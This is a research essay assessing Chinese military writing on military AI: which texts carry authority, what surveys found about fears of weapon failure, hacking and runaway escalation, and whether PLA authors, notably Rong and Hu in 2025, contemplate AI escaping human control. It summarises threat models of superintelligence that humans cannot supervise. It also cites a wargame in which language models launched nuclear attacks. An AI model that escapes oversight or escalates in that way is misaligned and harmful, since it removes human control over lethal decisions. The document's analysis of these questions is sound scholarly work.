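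The Academy's 2013 edition came out four years before Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization, so analysts who want a passage on AI usually quote the National Defense University's 2020 textbook. CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls this textbook an authoritative study reference for senior officers. That makes it good evidence of what the PLA teaches, but Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, treats it as doctrine and as a roadmap for China's military future, which is probably too strong. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, reported a year after the textbook appeared that the PLA had not yet adopted even a definition of intelligentization. Mayer also switches between texts of different authority without saying so. In a passage about the textbook and AGI, Mayer cites a 2024 journal article for the claim that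 the PLA regards AGI as an extension of intelligentization and not as an ethical dilemma.

### Does *PLA Daily* speak for the PLA?

Much of the Chinese evidence on AI control comes from *PLA Daily*, including Rong and Hu's question of whether people can truly control AGI. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's army, calls *PLA Daily* an authoritative newspaper of the Central Military Commission. He read about 370 articles on military theory that it printed in 2023, 132 of which discussed military AI, and drew conclusions from them about what "the PLA" knows and believes. Bresnick is more cautious. He read specialist journals instead and, in the absence of official guidance, uses their articles only to get a sense of how Chinese experts think.

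Distinguishing the newspaper from its contributors resolves part of this disagreement. *PLA Daily* belongs to the military leadership, as Takagi says. But according to Godwin and Miller, only its editorials and commentator articles represent it as an institution, and even in *People's Daily* a signed article commits only the person who signed it. So the Commission's ownership of the newspaper doesn't make an essay by two professors the Commission's opinion.

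Takagi's method still has merit. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, finds an "implicit authority" in military newspapers because the Party vets them and the PLA distributes them to the whole force. Editors who print dozens of articles on one theme presumably think their superiors will tolerate it, and a warning that appears many times in a year is unlikely to be one contributor's personal concern. A large sample of signed articles can therefore show what officers are allowed to say in front of the troops, but not which of the permitted opinions the leadership holds.

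A *PLA Daily* column of March 2021 printed opposing views on whether unmanned systems would take the leading role in future wars. Liang predicted that they would carry out nearly all combat, while Hong replied that humans would always be involved and must control the "right to fire". Because these views conflict, they cannot both be the PLA's position. Metcalf infers that the PLA, and by extension the Party, had not made up its mind. The editors may also have staged the debate to get readers thinking, since the column ended by urging them to work on the unanswered questions. Either way, quoting only one contributor would make the PLA seem either committed to human control or eager to do without humans.

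### How American texts rank

The American ranking depends mainly on who signs a text and who must follow it. Presidential memoranda outrank everything the Pentagon writes, which is why the White House could order an update of Directive 3000.09. Directives rank highest among the Pentagon's own texts because the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense signs them and they bind the whole department.

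The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues joint doctrine to tell commanders how the services fight together. Commanders must follow it unless exceptional circumstances require otherwise. It ranks next after directives because it allows this discretion and has to conform to the department's policy.

Strategies may carry the Secretary's own signature, but they state goals and priorities more than rules, and they also have to persuade Congress and allies. This can cause problems. Blasko, for example, found it extremely hard to reconcile the 2018 National Defense Strategy's claim that China sought regional hegemony "in the near-term" with the PLA's own low opinion of its abilities. A statement in a strategy about the dangers of AI is likewise part of a case for money and attention, even if its drafters believe it.

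Advisory reports rank lower still, because the department can ignore them. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts, proposed ethical principles for AI in 2019. They were the board's opinion until February 2020, when the Secretary of Defense adopted a version of them as department policy.

Articles by officers rank last as evidence of a defence establishment's views. Official publication can mean little. The American National Defense University published Godwin and Miller's study and the Pentagon cleared it for release, but its opening pages state that its opinions "do not necessarily represent the views of the Defense Department". Clearance means only that the public may read it. Takagi's article appeared in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a journal from the same press, though Takagi does not serve in the American military.

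The two rankings do not match exactly. An American officer may criticize Pentagon policy under his own name, so his article can state his beliefs frankly and still provide no evidence about his superiors. A Chinese officer has less freedom to criticize policy, so his article is better evidence of what his superiors will allow but poorer evidence of what he privately thinks.

### Authors who speak through foreigners

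Chinese authors have found ways to raise a concern without stating it as their own. Metcalf gives the example of a PLA researcher who thinks the PLA should worry about who is accountable when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The researcher will not write this, because plans for new technology are state secrets and only the Party may recommend policy. Instead he summarizes Western scholars who worry about accountability, and his colleagues understand that he thinks the PLA should worry too.

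A 2021 article by Zhang and Yang, scientists at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, fits this description. The PLA funded their research on the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons, and they cited only works from outside China. Someone who counted only the warnings PLA authors make in their own voice might leave out most of the article and underestimate how worried those authors are.

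Metcalf's reading is plausible but easy to abuse. If an open warning and a summary of somebody else's warning both show concern, hardly anything a PLA author writes could count against the reading. People also summarize foreign research for ordinary reasons, such as keeping colleagues informed or getting published, so an analyst needs some further sign that the author shares the worry. Zhang and Yang give one when they themselves argue that the best weapon systems at present combine humans with machines, partly because human judgement is safe and stable.

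PLA authors are not always so indirect. They repeat the "Five Incapables" bluntly, perhaps because the leadership had already endorsed that criticism and repeating it carried little risk. Metcalf, however, could find no public PLA policy on the ethics of military AI for authors to repeat. If this explanation is right, PLA authors should be most indirect on the AI questions that the Party has left open.

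### Warnings borrowed from American writers

The dangers of military AI that Takagi found in *PLA Daily* resemble those in American articles on the subject. Some of the vocabulary is also similar. Bassler and Noon point out that Chinese theorists write of "algorithmic warfare", much as Robert Work did when he was US Deputy Secretary of Defense. The PLA could have reached the same conclusions independently, since its engineers work with similar technology, but its authors also follow Western debates closely.

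Borrowing matters most when an analyst counts articles. Suppose twenty PLA articles warn that AI could deceive its operators, and fifteen of them take the point from the same American report. Those fifteen show that their authors thought the report worth repeating, which is some evidence of interest and weaker evidence of agreement, but they are not fifteen separate judgements about AI. Bassler and Noon concede that the theorists they read are not authoritative but think their shared themes offer a crucial glimpse into the PLA's thinking. Those themes reveal less about the PLA's thinking if the theorists share them because they read the same American writers.

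A borrowed warning can still be sincere. Most people get most of their beliefs about technology from others, and a general who learned to fear AI escape from an American book may fear it as much as the book's author does. But a writer who believes a warning and one who only repeats it can use identical words. Their choice of examples gives analysts some help in telling them apart. If a warning draws on a PLA exercise, a fault in a Chinese weapon or the needs of a Chinese headquarters, the author has at least tested the idea against something he knows. Hong's column in *PLA Daily* relied instead on the civilians killed by American drones. That example supports his argument about human control, but it is also a familiar complaint against the United States, which he might have made anyway.

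Metcalf thinks the Party's insistence on commanding the army gives PLA authors a reason of their own to worry about control, and he sees this behind their frequent demands that AI remain under human control. He also reports that none of the discussions of military AI ethics he read mentioned the Party. The authors may have thought the connection too obvious to spell out, but for now it is Metcalf's inference.

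### Texts written for foreign readers

Officials who write for foreigners have a purpose, such as looking responsible, constraining a rival or discouraging an attack, and stating what they believe may help or hinder it. Blasko found that none of the PLA's general criticisms of itself had appeared in the defence white papers, which are aimed at foreign readers. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Blasko added that Chinese publications in English rarely carry bad news about the PLA, while the Chinese-language press includes it within otherwise glowing reports. In *Assessing the PLA's Strengths and Weaknesses for Achieving the PRC's Goals*, Blasko and Gunnell expect Chinese leaders to show no doubts about the PLA's fighting ability when they meet foreigners in public.

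So the absence of a warning in a white paper that Chinese AI weapons may fail is very weak evidence that the PLA trusts them. It is also unsafe to infer distrust from warnings about AI in general. Unlike admissions about Chinese weapons, these do Beijing no harm and can support its case for international rules that would bind the United States.

Blasko denies that the self-criticism in the Chinese-language press is a trick to make foreigners underestimate the PLA. PLA units study these articles in compulsory political sessions, and commanders use them to justify training, so such a deception would mean misinforming the PLA's own soldiers for decades. This is a good reason to prefer Chinese-language texts, but they aren't neutral. The writers want soldiers to work harder, which gives them a motive to dwell on faults.

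### Placing four Chinese documents in the ranking

Metcalf discusses four documents that an analyst might cite on what the PLA believes about controlling AI.

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons. The Foreign Ministry published it, so it belongs with the ministry statements near the top of the ranking, and it shows what China was willing to tell other governments. It urges countries to follow "the principle of AI for good", obey international humanitarian law and prevent misuse, while letting each country observe its own national or regional ethical norms. These statements are so general that any government could sign them, whatever its generals feared. Metcalf cites a description of such documents as "more aspirational than actionable" and thinks they give little insight into the PLA's views.

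In April 2020, *PLA Daily* printed an article by Wu and Qiao on what they called the ethical black hole of intelligentized warfare. It is a signed theory article, so it commits only Wu and Qiao to its claims. Its publication shows that the editors let the whole force read that design flaws and program defects may cause smart weapons to "short-circuit", and that much research remained before people could control the technology. Because this is not evidence that the Commission agreed, an analyst who wrote that "the PLA warned" of a black hole would be overstating the article's authority.

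The exchange between Liang and Hong has the same rank but supports a different conclusion. The newspaper printed their opposite answers side by side, which is fairly good evidence that in March 2021 the PLA had no public line on how large a part humans should play in combat, but no evidence that it favoured either answer.

In 2019 four specialists at the Academy of Military Science published a paper on the risks of military AI in a journal of operations research. Among the dangers they listed was a superintelligence that could evolve by itself and might end in "machines controlling society or even enslaving humanity". Of the four documents, this is the only one in which Metcalf reports anything like AI escape, and it ranks lowest. It is weaker evidence of the Academy's view than *The Science of Military Strategy*, because four individuals wrote it and nothing indicates that other PLA departments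 reviewed it. It shows that people at the PLA's leading research institution knew of the idea and could publish it in a list of risks. It does not show how probable they thought it was or whether they had taken it from foreign writers. If the same warning appeared in the Academy's next edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, an analyst could attribute it to the Academy.

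## Reading Chinese military writing on unreliable systems and escalation

One paper can show that an idea has reached PLA authors, but not how many of them share it. Five surveys have sought broader evidence by reading a large body of Chinese military writing on AI. Most of the fears they report are of weapons that fail or crises that move faster than leaders can respond, and only a few passages could be about AI escape. The researchers seldom counted these fears, so it is hard to tell how common any of them is.

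### How the surveys chose their texts

The two earliest surveys cover nearly the same years. CSET's study used 58 journal articles by officers, defence engineers and academics. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) used 52 articles from six Party, state and military outlets, mostly newspapers, with 69 per cent coming from *PLA Daily*. The articles contained the phrases "military intelligentization" or "intelligent warfare" and were published from the day in October 2017 when Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization. These outlets do not publish research, so Pollpeter and Kerrigan caution that the opinions in them may not match what the technology can do.

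For his report on obstacles to military AI, Bresnick searched a Chinese database for journal articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts mentioned AI or machine learning together with a term such as "deterrence", "strategic stability" or "weapon". The search produced about 250 papers, as he explained in *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024). He kept the 130 relevant ones and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles.

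These choices affect the results. Someone who searches for articles on strategic stability will find many that express concern about it, and papers chosen because they discuss problems can't show how many Chinese experts see problems. The only usable proportion is 59 out of 130, or 45 per cent, but it covers every kind of obstacle, including poor sensors and slow data links.

Bresnick drew on this report for his later review of more than 50 articles on escalation, so the two are not independent. Takagi avoided the problem of search terms by reading every article on military theory that *PLA Daily* printed in 2023, but his sample covers only one newspaper and one year.

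| Survey | Texts | Period | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 58 journal articles | 2016–2020 | The summary says which arguments were most frequent, without numbers |
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | 52 articles, mostly from newspapers | October 2017 to December 2020 | Some themes, including ethics, but few warnings |
| Bresnick, on obstacles | 130 journal articles, 59 of them closely | 2020–2022 | Papers that discuss obstacles, but not each warning |
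| Bresnick, on escalation | More than 50 academic articles | Draws on the report above | No numbers, only "almost every paper" that touched on escalation |
| Takagi | About 370 theory articles, 132 of them on military AI | 2023 | The uses of AI, but not its dangers |

### Faults, bad data and weak testing

The Chinese writers covered in Bresnick's report on obstacles to military AI complain most that they can't trust AI systems. They call present-day AI "weak", meaning that it can handle only specific, clearly bounded tasks. It can't make value judgements or tell combatants from civilians, and it may break down when battlefield conditions change. Its makers often can't explain its conclusions. One concern is that using poorly explained algorithms in nuclear command or early warning would be risky.

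These writers fear that AI will malfunction because it is not capable enough, whereas an AI would have to be very capable to escape control by defeating its operators' attempts to correct it. They might think differently about future systems, but their complaints that today's software is fragile are not evidence either way.

Many of the faults they expect come from bad data. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so it has little combat data to train weapons on. Exercises supply some, but they lack the scale and intensity of real battle. Bresnick cites a Dalian Naval Academy paper that describes military records still kept in hard copy, which other units can't use to train their own systems. A real war would produce plenty of data, but some authors doubt that anyone could label it reliably while the enemy was using deception.

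Takagi found similar worries in *PLA Daily* that reconnaissance and intercepted communications yield unlabelled data, and that camouflage mixes false information with true. Some contributors extend these worries to language models such as ChatGPT, which they expect to give more or less random answers on military matters missing from their training data.

Weak testing makes such faults more dangerous, because they may not show up before a war. The Chinese writers Bresnick cites point out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and that tests are expensive and can cause accidents. China also lacks common standards for testing. A drone that works alone may still fail as part of a swarm, so some writers want engineers to test each component first and then the whole system. In an interview with McBrien and colleagues, Bresnick said his impression was that China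 is only beginning to work out how to test military AI.

These writings don't sound like the work of an army indifferent to the risks of AI. Bresnick says he began his research partly because people in Washington kept telling him that China cared less about those risks than the United States did, and their evidence never satisfied him. His findings are good evidence against that claim. But officers have ordinary professional reasons to want weapons that work, and those reasons could explain nearly everything in this part of the literature.

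### Hacking and deference to machines

Chinese authors also expect enemies to interfere with AI. The experts in CSET's study worried about adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model misinterpret them, and about cyber weaknesses in command systems. Bresnick describes a paper by PLA-affiliated authors that cites a 2011 cyberattack affecting American Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. They reason that if the most advanced military can suffer an intrusion, any other can too. Other authors fear that an enemy could take full control of a system or already be inside a network undetected.

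PLA writers have a concrete picture of enemy takeover. One article in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample describes how Russian troops used electronic warfare to seize 6 of 13 drones attacking their air base in Syria. The article presents this as an early example of a method for winning wars.

Warnings that commanders will defer to the machine are harder to find. Bresnick reports a concern about automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a computer recommends. But the minority in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample who expect machines to replace people seem to regard that replacement as progress. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, finds that whenever *PLA Daily* discusses AI and command, it reassures readers that final authority belongs to the human commander. This establishes who should decide, but a commander could hold final authority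 and still approve every recommendation the machine makes.

### What "some" and "many" leave out

Among the 132 articles on military AI, Takagi found 40 on its use in decision-making, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on operations to influence what people think, and 10 on situational awareness. These counts show that *PLA Daily* gave much more space to AI as an aid to commanders than as an aid to reconnaissance. Takagi gives no counts for articles on the dangers, writing only that "many" or "some" mention them, so readers can't tell whether "some" means three articles or thirty.

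Pollpeter and Kerrigan counted 34 articles on cooperation between humans and machines and 11 on ethics. The ethics count is the closest their survey comes to a count of warnings, but it doesn't measure fears about losing control. Of the three topics they include under ethics, only indiscriminate killing by machines is clearly about weapon failure. The other two are the worry that remote warfare will make soldiers numb to killing and the question of whom to blame when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people.

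Bresnick's report on obstacles includes a table of 20 concerns about trustworthiness, of which eight are about explainability and two are about controllability. He offers these as examples, so the counts don't show that Chinese experts worry four times as much about understanding AI as about controlling it. A few entries also look like parts of a single statement, since he lists "significant limitations" in reliability, robustness and predictability separately.

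Without counts, an analyst can't tell whether a fear is typical or eccentric, whether it became more common between 2016 and 2023, or how many authors wrote about the same weapons and saw no danger. The last number matters a great deal, because warnings about losing control in 10 of *PLA Daily*'s 27 articles on unmanned weapons would suggest that the fear was common, while a warning in only one would suggest that it was unusual.

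The surveys also seem to disagree about escalation, and counts of papers might settle the matter. Several of the writers Pollpeter and Kerrigan surveyed thought AI would make it easier to strike first, and one called the ability to do so the "eternal winning mechanism" of warfare. Yet Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no discussion of whether first strikes would cause escalation. In Bresnick's review, almost every paper that discussed AI's effect on escalation said it would make dangerous spirals harder to control.

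Place of publication explains this difference better than the passing of time does. The experts in CSET's study wrote in roughly the same years as Pollpeter and Kerrigan's, and when they argued that AI would undermine stability, the danger they raised most often was miscalculation, escalation or a weaker ability to retaliate. Specialists writing for one another in journals can dwell on how a war might go wrong, while people writing for a troops' newspaper have more reason to explain how to win it. But Takagi did find warnings about escalation in *PLA Daily* in 2023. The newspaper may have changed by then, or his complete sample may have caught articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan's two search phrases missed.

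### How a crisis could outrun its leaders

The surveys supply different parts of the argument that AI could cause runaway escalation. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. AI shortens the time between detecting a target and attacking it. Some writers expect machines to cut decisions from seconds to milliseconds or less.
2. A side that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, so both sides hand more decisions to machines.
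3. During a crisis, one side's system does something ambiguous. It may have malfunctioned, an enemy may have tampered with it, or it may have followed its instructions in a situation that nobody had imagined. The other side can't tell which, and the system's own operators may not know either.
4. The other side's system responds at once, and the first system responds to that. By the time political leaders hear about it, several exchanges have taken place, and each government has reason to think that the other attacked deliberately.
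5. If the exchanges threaten nuclear weapons or the networks that command them, a government may fear that it will soon be unable to retaliate, and may use its weapons while it still can.

In a hypothetical example, a Chinese air-defence system mistakes an American drone for a missile and shoots it down. American software then classifies the radar that guided the shot as a threat and destroys it. A commander in wartime might have approved either action, but nobody has decided to start a war. Stock exchanges face a similar problem and halt trading when automated selling drives prices down too fast, but two opposing armies have no higher authority that could halt their systems.

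Some of the fear is about AI that works well. CSET found Chinese experts particularly concerned that American AI would overwhelm their air defences, expose their command systems or leave them less time to respond to an attack. One example was the AGM-158C, an American anti-ship missile that uses AI. CSET also found that these experts tended to overestimate American capabilities, much as Americans in the Cold War believed in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. So a Chinese author who writes that AI threatens stability may be worried about American capabilities rather than unreliable AI.

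Foreign analysts make a similar argument about the PLA. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, expects the risk of escalation to rise if the PLA adopts AI-enabled command, because of a lack of understanding of how decisions are formed and what data they are based on. So the third step doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Chinese thinking, and Chinese authors may have reached it through the same reasoning.

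A few Chinese writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample do not accept the conclusion. They compare the destructive power of AI-enabled systems to that of nuclear weapons and expect states to restrain themselves for that reason. This is a weak reply, because the argument does not require anyone to want a war. Others in the sample think war will become more likely for the simpler reason that robots are cheap and no one dies when they are lost.

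The worry also appears in writing from after the period the surveys cover. The Jamestown Foundation describes an April 2025 article by Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, who argued that building AI into nuclear command systems would increase the risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation.

### The PLA's theory that it can control a war

The escalation argument is awkward for the PLA because its theorists have long taught that commanders can control the course of a war. An earlier CNA study drew on more than two dozen PLA writings about conventional conflict, most of them issued since 2008. According to these writings, higher authorities had made controlling crises and conflicts an essential mission. PLA writers place confrontations on a scale from crisis through military crisis, armed conflict and local war to total war, and the commander's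 objectives depend on the stage reached.

Kaufman (2023), in *PRC Views On Controlling Escalation In A Conflict*, found that Chinese writers over two decades were confident that escalation could be controlled with the right tools and in the right conditions. They believed that planners could forecast how a conflict would develop, use quantitative methods to compare every possible course of action, and remove human error. The analyst Laird wrote in 2017 that Chinese analysts regard escalation as an "engineering problem", a description that Asia Times endorses.

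Control in this sense can include deliberate escalation. According to Bresnick, official PLA guidance from 2013 holds that measured escalation can help achieve political objectives. A government that believes this may send ships or aircraft closer to an opponent, expecting to gain from the crisis and to end it when it chooses.

If the journal authors are right, AI undermines nearly every part of this theory. Planners can't calculate the course of a crisis if it depends on systems whose behaviour their own engineers can't predict. Replacing people with machines may remove human error, but it adds machine error, which is less familiar. Measured escalation also needs pauses in which the opponent can recognize a limited step as limited and leaders can decide whether to take another, and the fourth step of the argument above has no such pauses. A crisis that nobody can stop at a chosen point is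 of little use to Beijing.

The same technology could also strengthen the theory. Asia Times quotes Kaufman's observation that PLA planners "may become increasingly confident in their ability to control escalation" as their technology improves. With better sensors and faster analysis, commanders would know more about what the enemy was doing, as the experts in Bresnick's report on obstacles hope. Whether AI adds to uncertainty or reduces it probably depends on how reliable it is, and therefore on data and testing.

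The older theory seems to have remained in place so far. Bresnick saw no indication in 2024 that Beijing would soon change its guidance on crises. The articles he read are also slightly closer to earlier thinking than they appear, because Chinese theorists already had doubts about controlling a *nuclear* conflict, and some PLA writers had begun to discuss accidental escalation before AI became a major subject.

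Kaufman describes PLA planners as more averse to uncertainty than to risk, which would explain much of their alarm about AI. A planner who accepts a calculated one-in-ten chance of disaster may still object strongly to a system whose chance of failure nobody can estimate, even if the system always obeys an order to stop. Warnings that AI will make crises "uncontrollable" are therefore weak evidence that anyone in the PLA believes in AI escape, since one would expect the PLA to give them either way.

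### Three passages about weapons out of control

Some passages in the surveys describe losing control of the machines themselves. The off-switch test can sort these passages only provisionally, because the surveys give them in English, mostly paraphrased.

Takagi reports warnings in *PLA Daily* in 2023 that unmanned weapons may lose control and act "contrary to the human operator's intentions". That phrase could describe an ordinary malfunction, such as a rifle jamming, as well as a weapon with intentions of its own. One of the articles insists on preventing flaws in design and manufacture, and on not separating weapons completely from human control. The danger it describes comes from avoidable human mistakes, so it is a case of weapon failure. Takagi also found a related fear that AI without ethics or empathy might get out of control and kill innocent people indiscriminately. This is weapon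 failure too, because the machine described lacks judgement but doesn't stop anybody from switching it off.

In the second passage, from Bresnick's review, Chinese experts warn that autonomous systems could push the combatants in a crisis towards "infinite escalation". They fear runaway escalation by the combatants, and the passage does not describe any system resisting its operators.

The third passage, from an October 2019 article by Li Xu, is harder to classify. Pollpeter and Kerrigan translate the article's title as "Intelligent Warfare Will Not Let People Walk Away". In their summary, Li Xu accepts that autonomous systems may eventually not need human control, but argues that only humans can decide when and how to use them, and that giving machines total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race".

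Li Xu's warning of a threat to all of humanity arguably goes beyond weapon failure. Faulty drones kill the people near them, and even a badly designed swarm runs out of fuel. To threaten all of humanity, machines would have to keep going after people wanted them to stop, which is close to the definition of AI escape. There are some similar claims elsewhere. One of the two entries on controllability in Bresnick's table warns that "Humans may not be able to totally control AI systems, which could endanger society," which is also a far larger danger than a stray missile. Some of the *PLA Daily* articles that Takagi read say that AI won't surpass human intelligence until the "technological singularity", usually understood as the point at which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding. The word "until" implies that there could be a time when humans no longer rule the battlefield.

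This case relies too much on the size of the disaster. A nuclear war that began with a false alarm could also be a disaster for all of humanity, even if the machines involved obeyed every order. The disaster Li Xu describes follows from a human decision to give up control, and the article's purpose is to persuade commanders not to make that decision. Li Xu also argues that every weapon has an Achilles heel, and that human ingenuity will degrade, control and destroy intelligent weapons. These are presumably the enemy's weapons, but someone so sure that people can defeat such machines probably doesn't expect them to become unstoppable.

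The other two pieces of evidence are weaker. Humans could lack *total* control of AI and still control it well enough, and Bresnick's one-line paraphrase doesn't indicate what would go wrong. An AI that surpasses human intelligence may or may not obey humans.

Someone who believed in AI escape could also have written Li Xu's sentence, since anyone who thought that machines with total autonomy could never be brought back under control would urge commanders not to grant it. The passage is best left unclassified because it could refer to weapon failure, a catastrophic war or AI escape. AI escape is the least likely of the three, since the article expresses confidence in human ingenuity.

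Takagi's survey gives another reason to doubt that *PLA Daily*'s contributors had AI escape in mind. Some of them predict that AI will direct unmanned weapons in future wars, use tactics that defy human common sense, and upgrade itself at high speed. Someone who feared AI escape would have good reason to ask whether such a system would still take orders. Takagi presents these predictions as part of the argument for adopting AI. He discusses its dangers separately, so he may have placed a warning from the same article under another heading, but he doesn't report anyone connecting the predictions to a loss of control.

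## Reading Chinese military writing on AI that humans cannot control

In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in *PLA Daily* on January 21, 2025, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng asked whether a highly capable AI would keep taking orders. Takagi's account of the newspaper's 2023 articles does not include this question. The article is the clearest known case of PLA authors raising AI escape in writing for the troops, so its exact wording matters.

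### Who Rong and Hu are

Both men belong to the College of Joint Operations at the PLA's National Defense University, which answers directly to the Central Military Commission and trains the most senior commanders. Hu is a professor and engineer who held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Xi signed the order for one of Hu's military honours. By 2020, Hu's audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform.

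The translator, who published an AI-assisted English version in 2026, argues that when someone like Hu writes about AGI in *PLA Daily*, "it is not futurism". That seems right, since Hu has spent his career on military computing. The translator also thinks it would be wrong to assume that strategic thinking about AGI is absent from the highest levels in China. The article is poor evidence of such thinking, because Hu teaches generals but does not decide what they think. It appeared on page seven, as a signed article in a long-running column on intelligentized warfare.

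### The argument in order

Rong and Hu first argue that AGI would do more than improve existing weapons. They recall that many countries once expected too much of cyberweapons, but say AGI is different because it would react faster and know more than people and, above all, would speed up science. They say autonomous weapons equipped with it would be strong in attack and hard to stop.

Rong and Hu then ask whether AGI could end war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars begin when the two sides misjudge each other's strength or will, so more accurate machine assessments might prevent them. Rong and Hu accept part of this argument, but they write that AGI is opaque and unpredictable and that nobody has practical experience with it, so it would create an "artificial intelligence fog" of its own. Accurate forecasts could also make leaders overconfident. And if AGI gives the attacker an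 advantage, each side's best option is to strike first.

Their third question is whether AGI could become the ultimate deterrent. They say AGI loses much of its power to deter if a state doesn't let it fire weapons, but letting it do so means that machines with no stake in human life decide who dies. They mention an experiment in which language models playing a wargame launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral posture. The passage on controlling a superior intelligence comes next.

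In the fourth part, Rong and Hu draw on the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who says that computers don't need killer robots because they can get humans to pull the trigger. Harari is describing a machine that manipulates people for its own ends, which would be AI escape. Rong and Hu warn instead that "those with malicious intent", presumably people, could use AGI's command of language to control a nation's will to fight. They conclude that the form of war may change but its essence will not, because war depends on "human nature", meaning culture, history, behaviour and values, which AI can hardly reproduce.

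Finally, they ask whether AGI could rewrite the theory of war. They doubt it, because war is a practical matter and they think AGI is incapable of practice.

### What they assert and what they only ask

The passage on control is six sentences long in English. Rong and Hu write that AGI may surpass humans one day, and they ask whether people would then be unable to supervise it. They report that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has never seen a lower intelligence control a higher one. They add that some research teams believe humans may be unable to supervise superintelligent AI. They then ask whether humans can truly control AGI and call this a question worth deep reflection. Only that last remark is a plain assertion of their own. They present humans losing control only as a possibility, a question or somebody else's opinion.

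Rong and Hu raise the idea of AI escape, or something very close to it. If people lose control because the machine is more intelligent than they are, further testing won't help much, and the machine could presumably anticipate attempts to switch it off. But Rong and Hu don't describe how an AI would escape, and they don't mention a system that hides its actions, copies itself or refuses an order.

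Rong and Hu leave the question about control open. Elsewhere in the article, they answer their own questions when they have a view, saying that AGI will not make war disappear or change its essence. This counts against reading the question about control as a statement of firm belief. The case for that reading is that writers often phrase firm beliefs as questions, and that Metcalf describes PLA authors who speak through foreigners, as Rong and Hu could be doing with Hinton.

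There is also little independent evidence that Rong and Hu share Hinton's worry. They insist that AI remain under human control and want it "aligned" with human values, probably borrowing the word from writing on AI safety. But their reasons are that people might misuse AI in a moment of passion and that AI absorbs bias from the humans who train it, not that a machine might resist control. The translator found the first reason strange, and it supports controlling people at least as much as it supports controlling AI.

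The worry may also come largely from abroad. Hu built wargames for the PLA, yet the wargaming study in the article is American. The article credits it to Cornell University, but its researchers worked at Stanford and other institutions. According to the translator, they posted it on a preprint server hosted at Cornell, and journalists shortened this to "Cornell University". Rong and Hu were therefore probably relying on press reports. Secrecy may have kept Hu from citing his own games, but the passage as printed contains nothing from Chinese experience.

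Their closing advice is to embrace AGI boldly but cautiously, by understanding it, studying it and strengthening oversight. Readers must first consider how to cooperate with AGI and how to guard against an adversary's surprise attack with it. An adversary can launch such an attack only if its AGI obeys. Someone who thought AI escape likely would have had good reason to worry first about the PLA's own systems. The order of priorities may reflect the readership, since a brigade commander can prepare for an attack but can do nothing about superintelligence. An afterword by an editor, Ye Chaoyang, makes the matter seem less urgent still, remarking that whenever people think they have covered 90 per cent of the way to general-purpose AI, they find they may have covered barely 10.

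### Did anyone follow it up?

The translator claims that the article's discussion of AGI as a potentially uncontrollable technology "did not generate a visible follow-on", and that PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement, command networks and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The best independent check is RAND's study of PLA-affiliated journals, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026), which found little attention to "uncontrolled AI agency". The journals' writers worried about scarce data, hidden backdoors, officers who don't understand AI, and models that invent facts. Some feared that AI would make errors so unlike human ones that its users would overlook them.

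Wang and colleagues can't tell why the subject is missing. PLA researchers may not be interested in it or may not appreciate the risk. They may discuss it only in classified or internal journals, or they may think it belongs to civilian researchers. The choice of journals could also explain part of the gap, since many are engineering titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, which are unlikely to publish essays on superintelligence. Wang and colleagues also found little on escalation, although it was a common subject in the articles that Bresnick read, so a subject missing from one set of journals may still appear in others.

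The translator's claim therefore looks right for the question Rong and Hu asked, but this conclusion is provisional because RAND's sample ends six months after their article appeared. Chinese military sources have since published a great deal on the broader question of whether humans will keep control of military AI.

### The ministry's *Terminator* remark

On March 11, 2026, Jiang Bin, a senior colonel and spokesman for China's defence ministry, answered a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted military use of American companies' AI, and that American forces had relied heavily on AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The demand had led to a public quarrel in which Anthropic refused to let its Claude models be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal warfare and the Pentagon blacklisted the company, according to Dawn's *China warns US AI military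 use can create 'Terminator' world*.

China's Ministry of National Defense published Jiang's answer, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, in Chinese and English. He objected to unrestricted military use of AI, using it against other countries' sovereignty, giving it too much influence over decisions in war, and letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. He said these choices would erode ethics and responsibility and might lead to 技术失控, which the ministry translates as "technological runaway". He added that they could even bring about the disaster in *The Terminator*, a 1984 film about machines that fight humans.

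The film's plot is about AI escape, but people also use the film as shorthand for killer robots. Each cause that Jiang named was a choice made by people, and he described no system that would resist correction. His remedy was that humans should stay in charge, which someone could propose whether they feared faulty weapons, runaway escalation or AI escape.

Jiang was speaking to foreign governments at least as much as to Chinese readers. He ended by offering to work with other countries through the United Nations. The English text includes a promise that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control", while the Chinese says only that humans should lead (由人主导) in military applications of AI. *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua, includes the promise in its first sentence. An analyst who read only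 English would credit the ministry with a specific commitment about weapons that Jiang did not make in Chinese.

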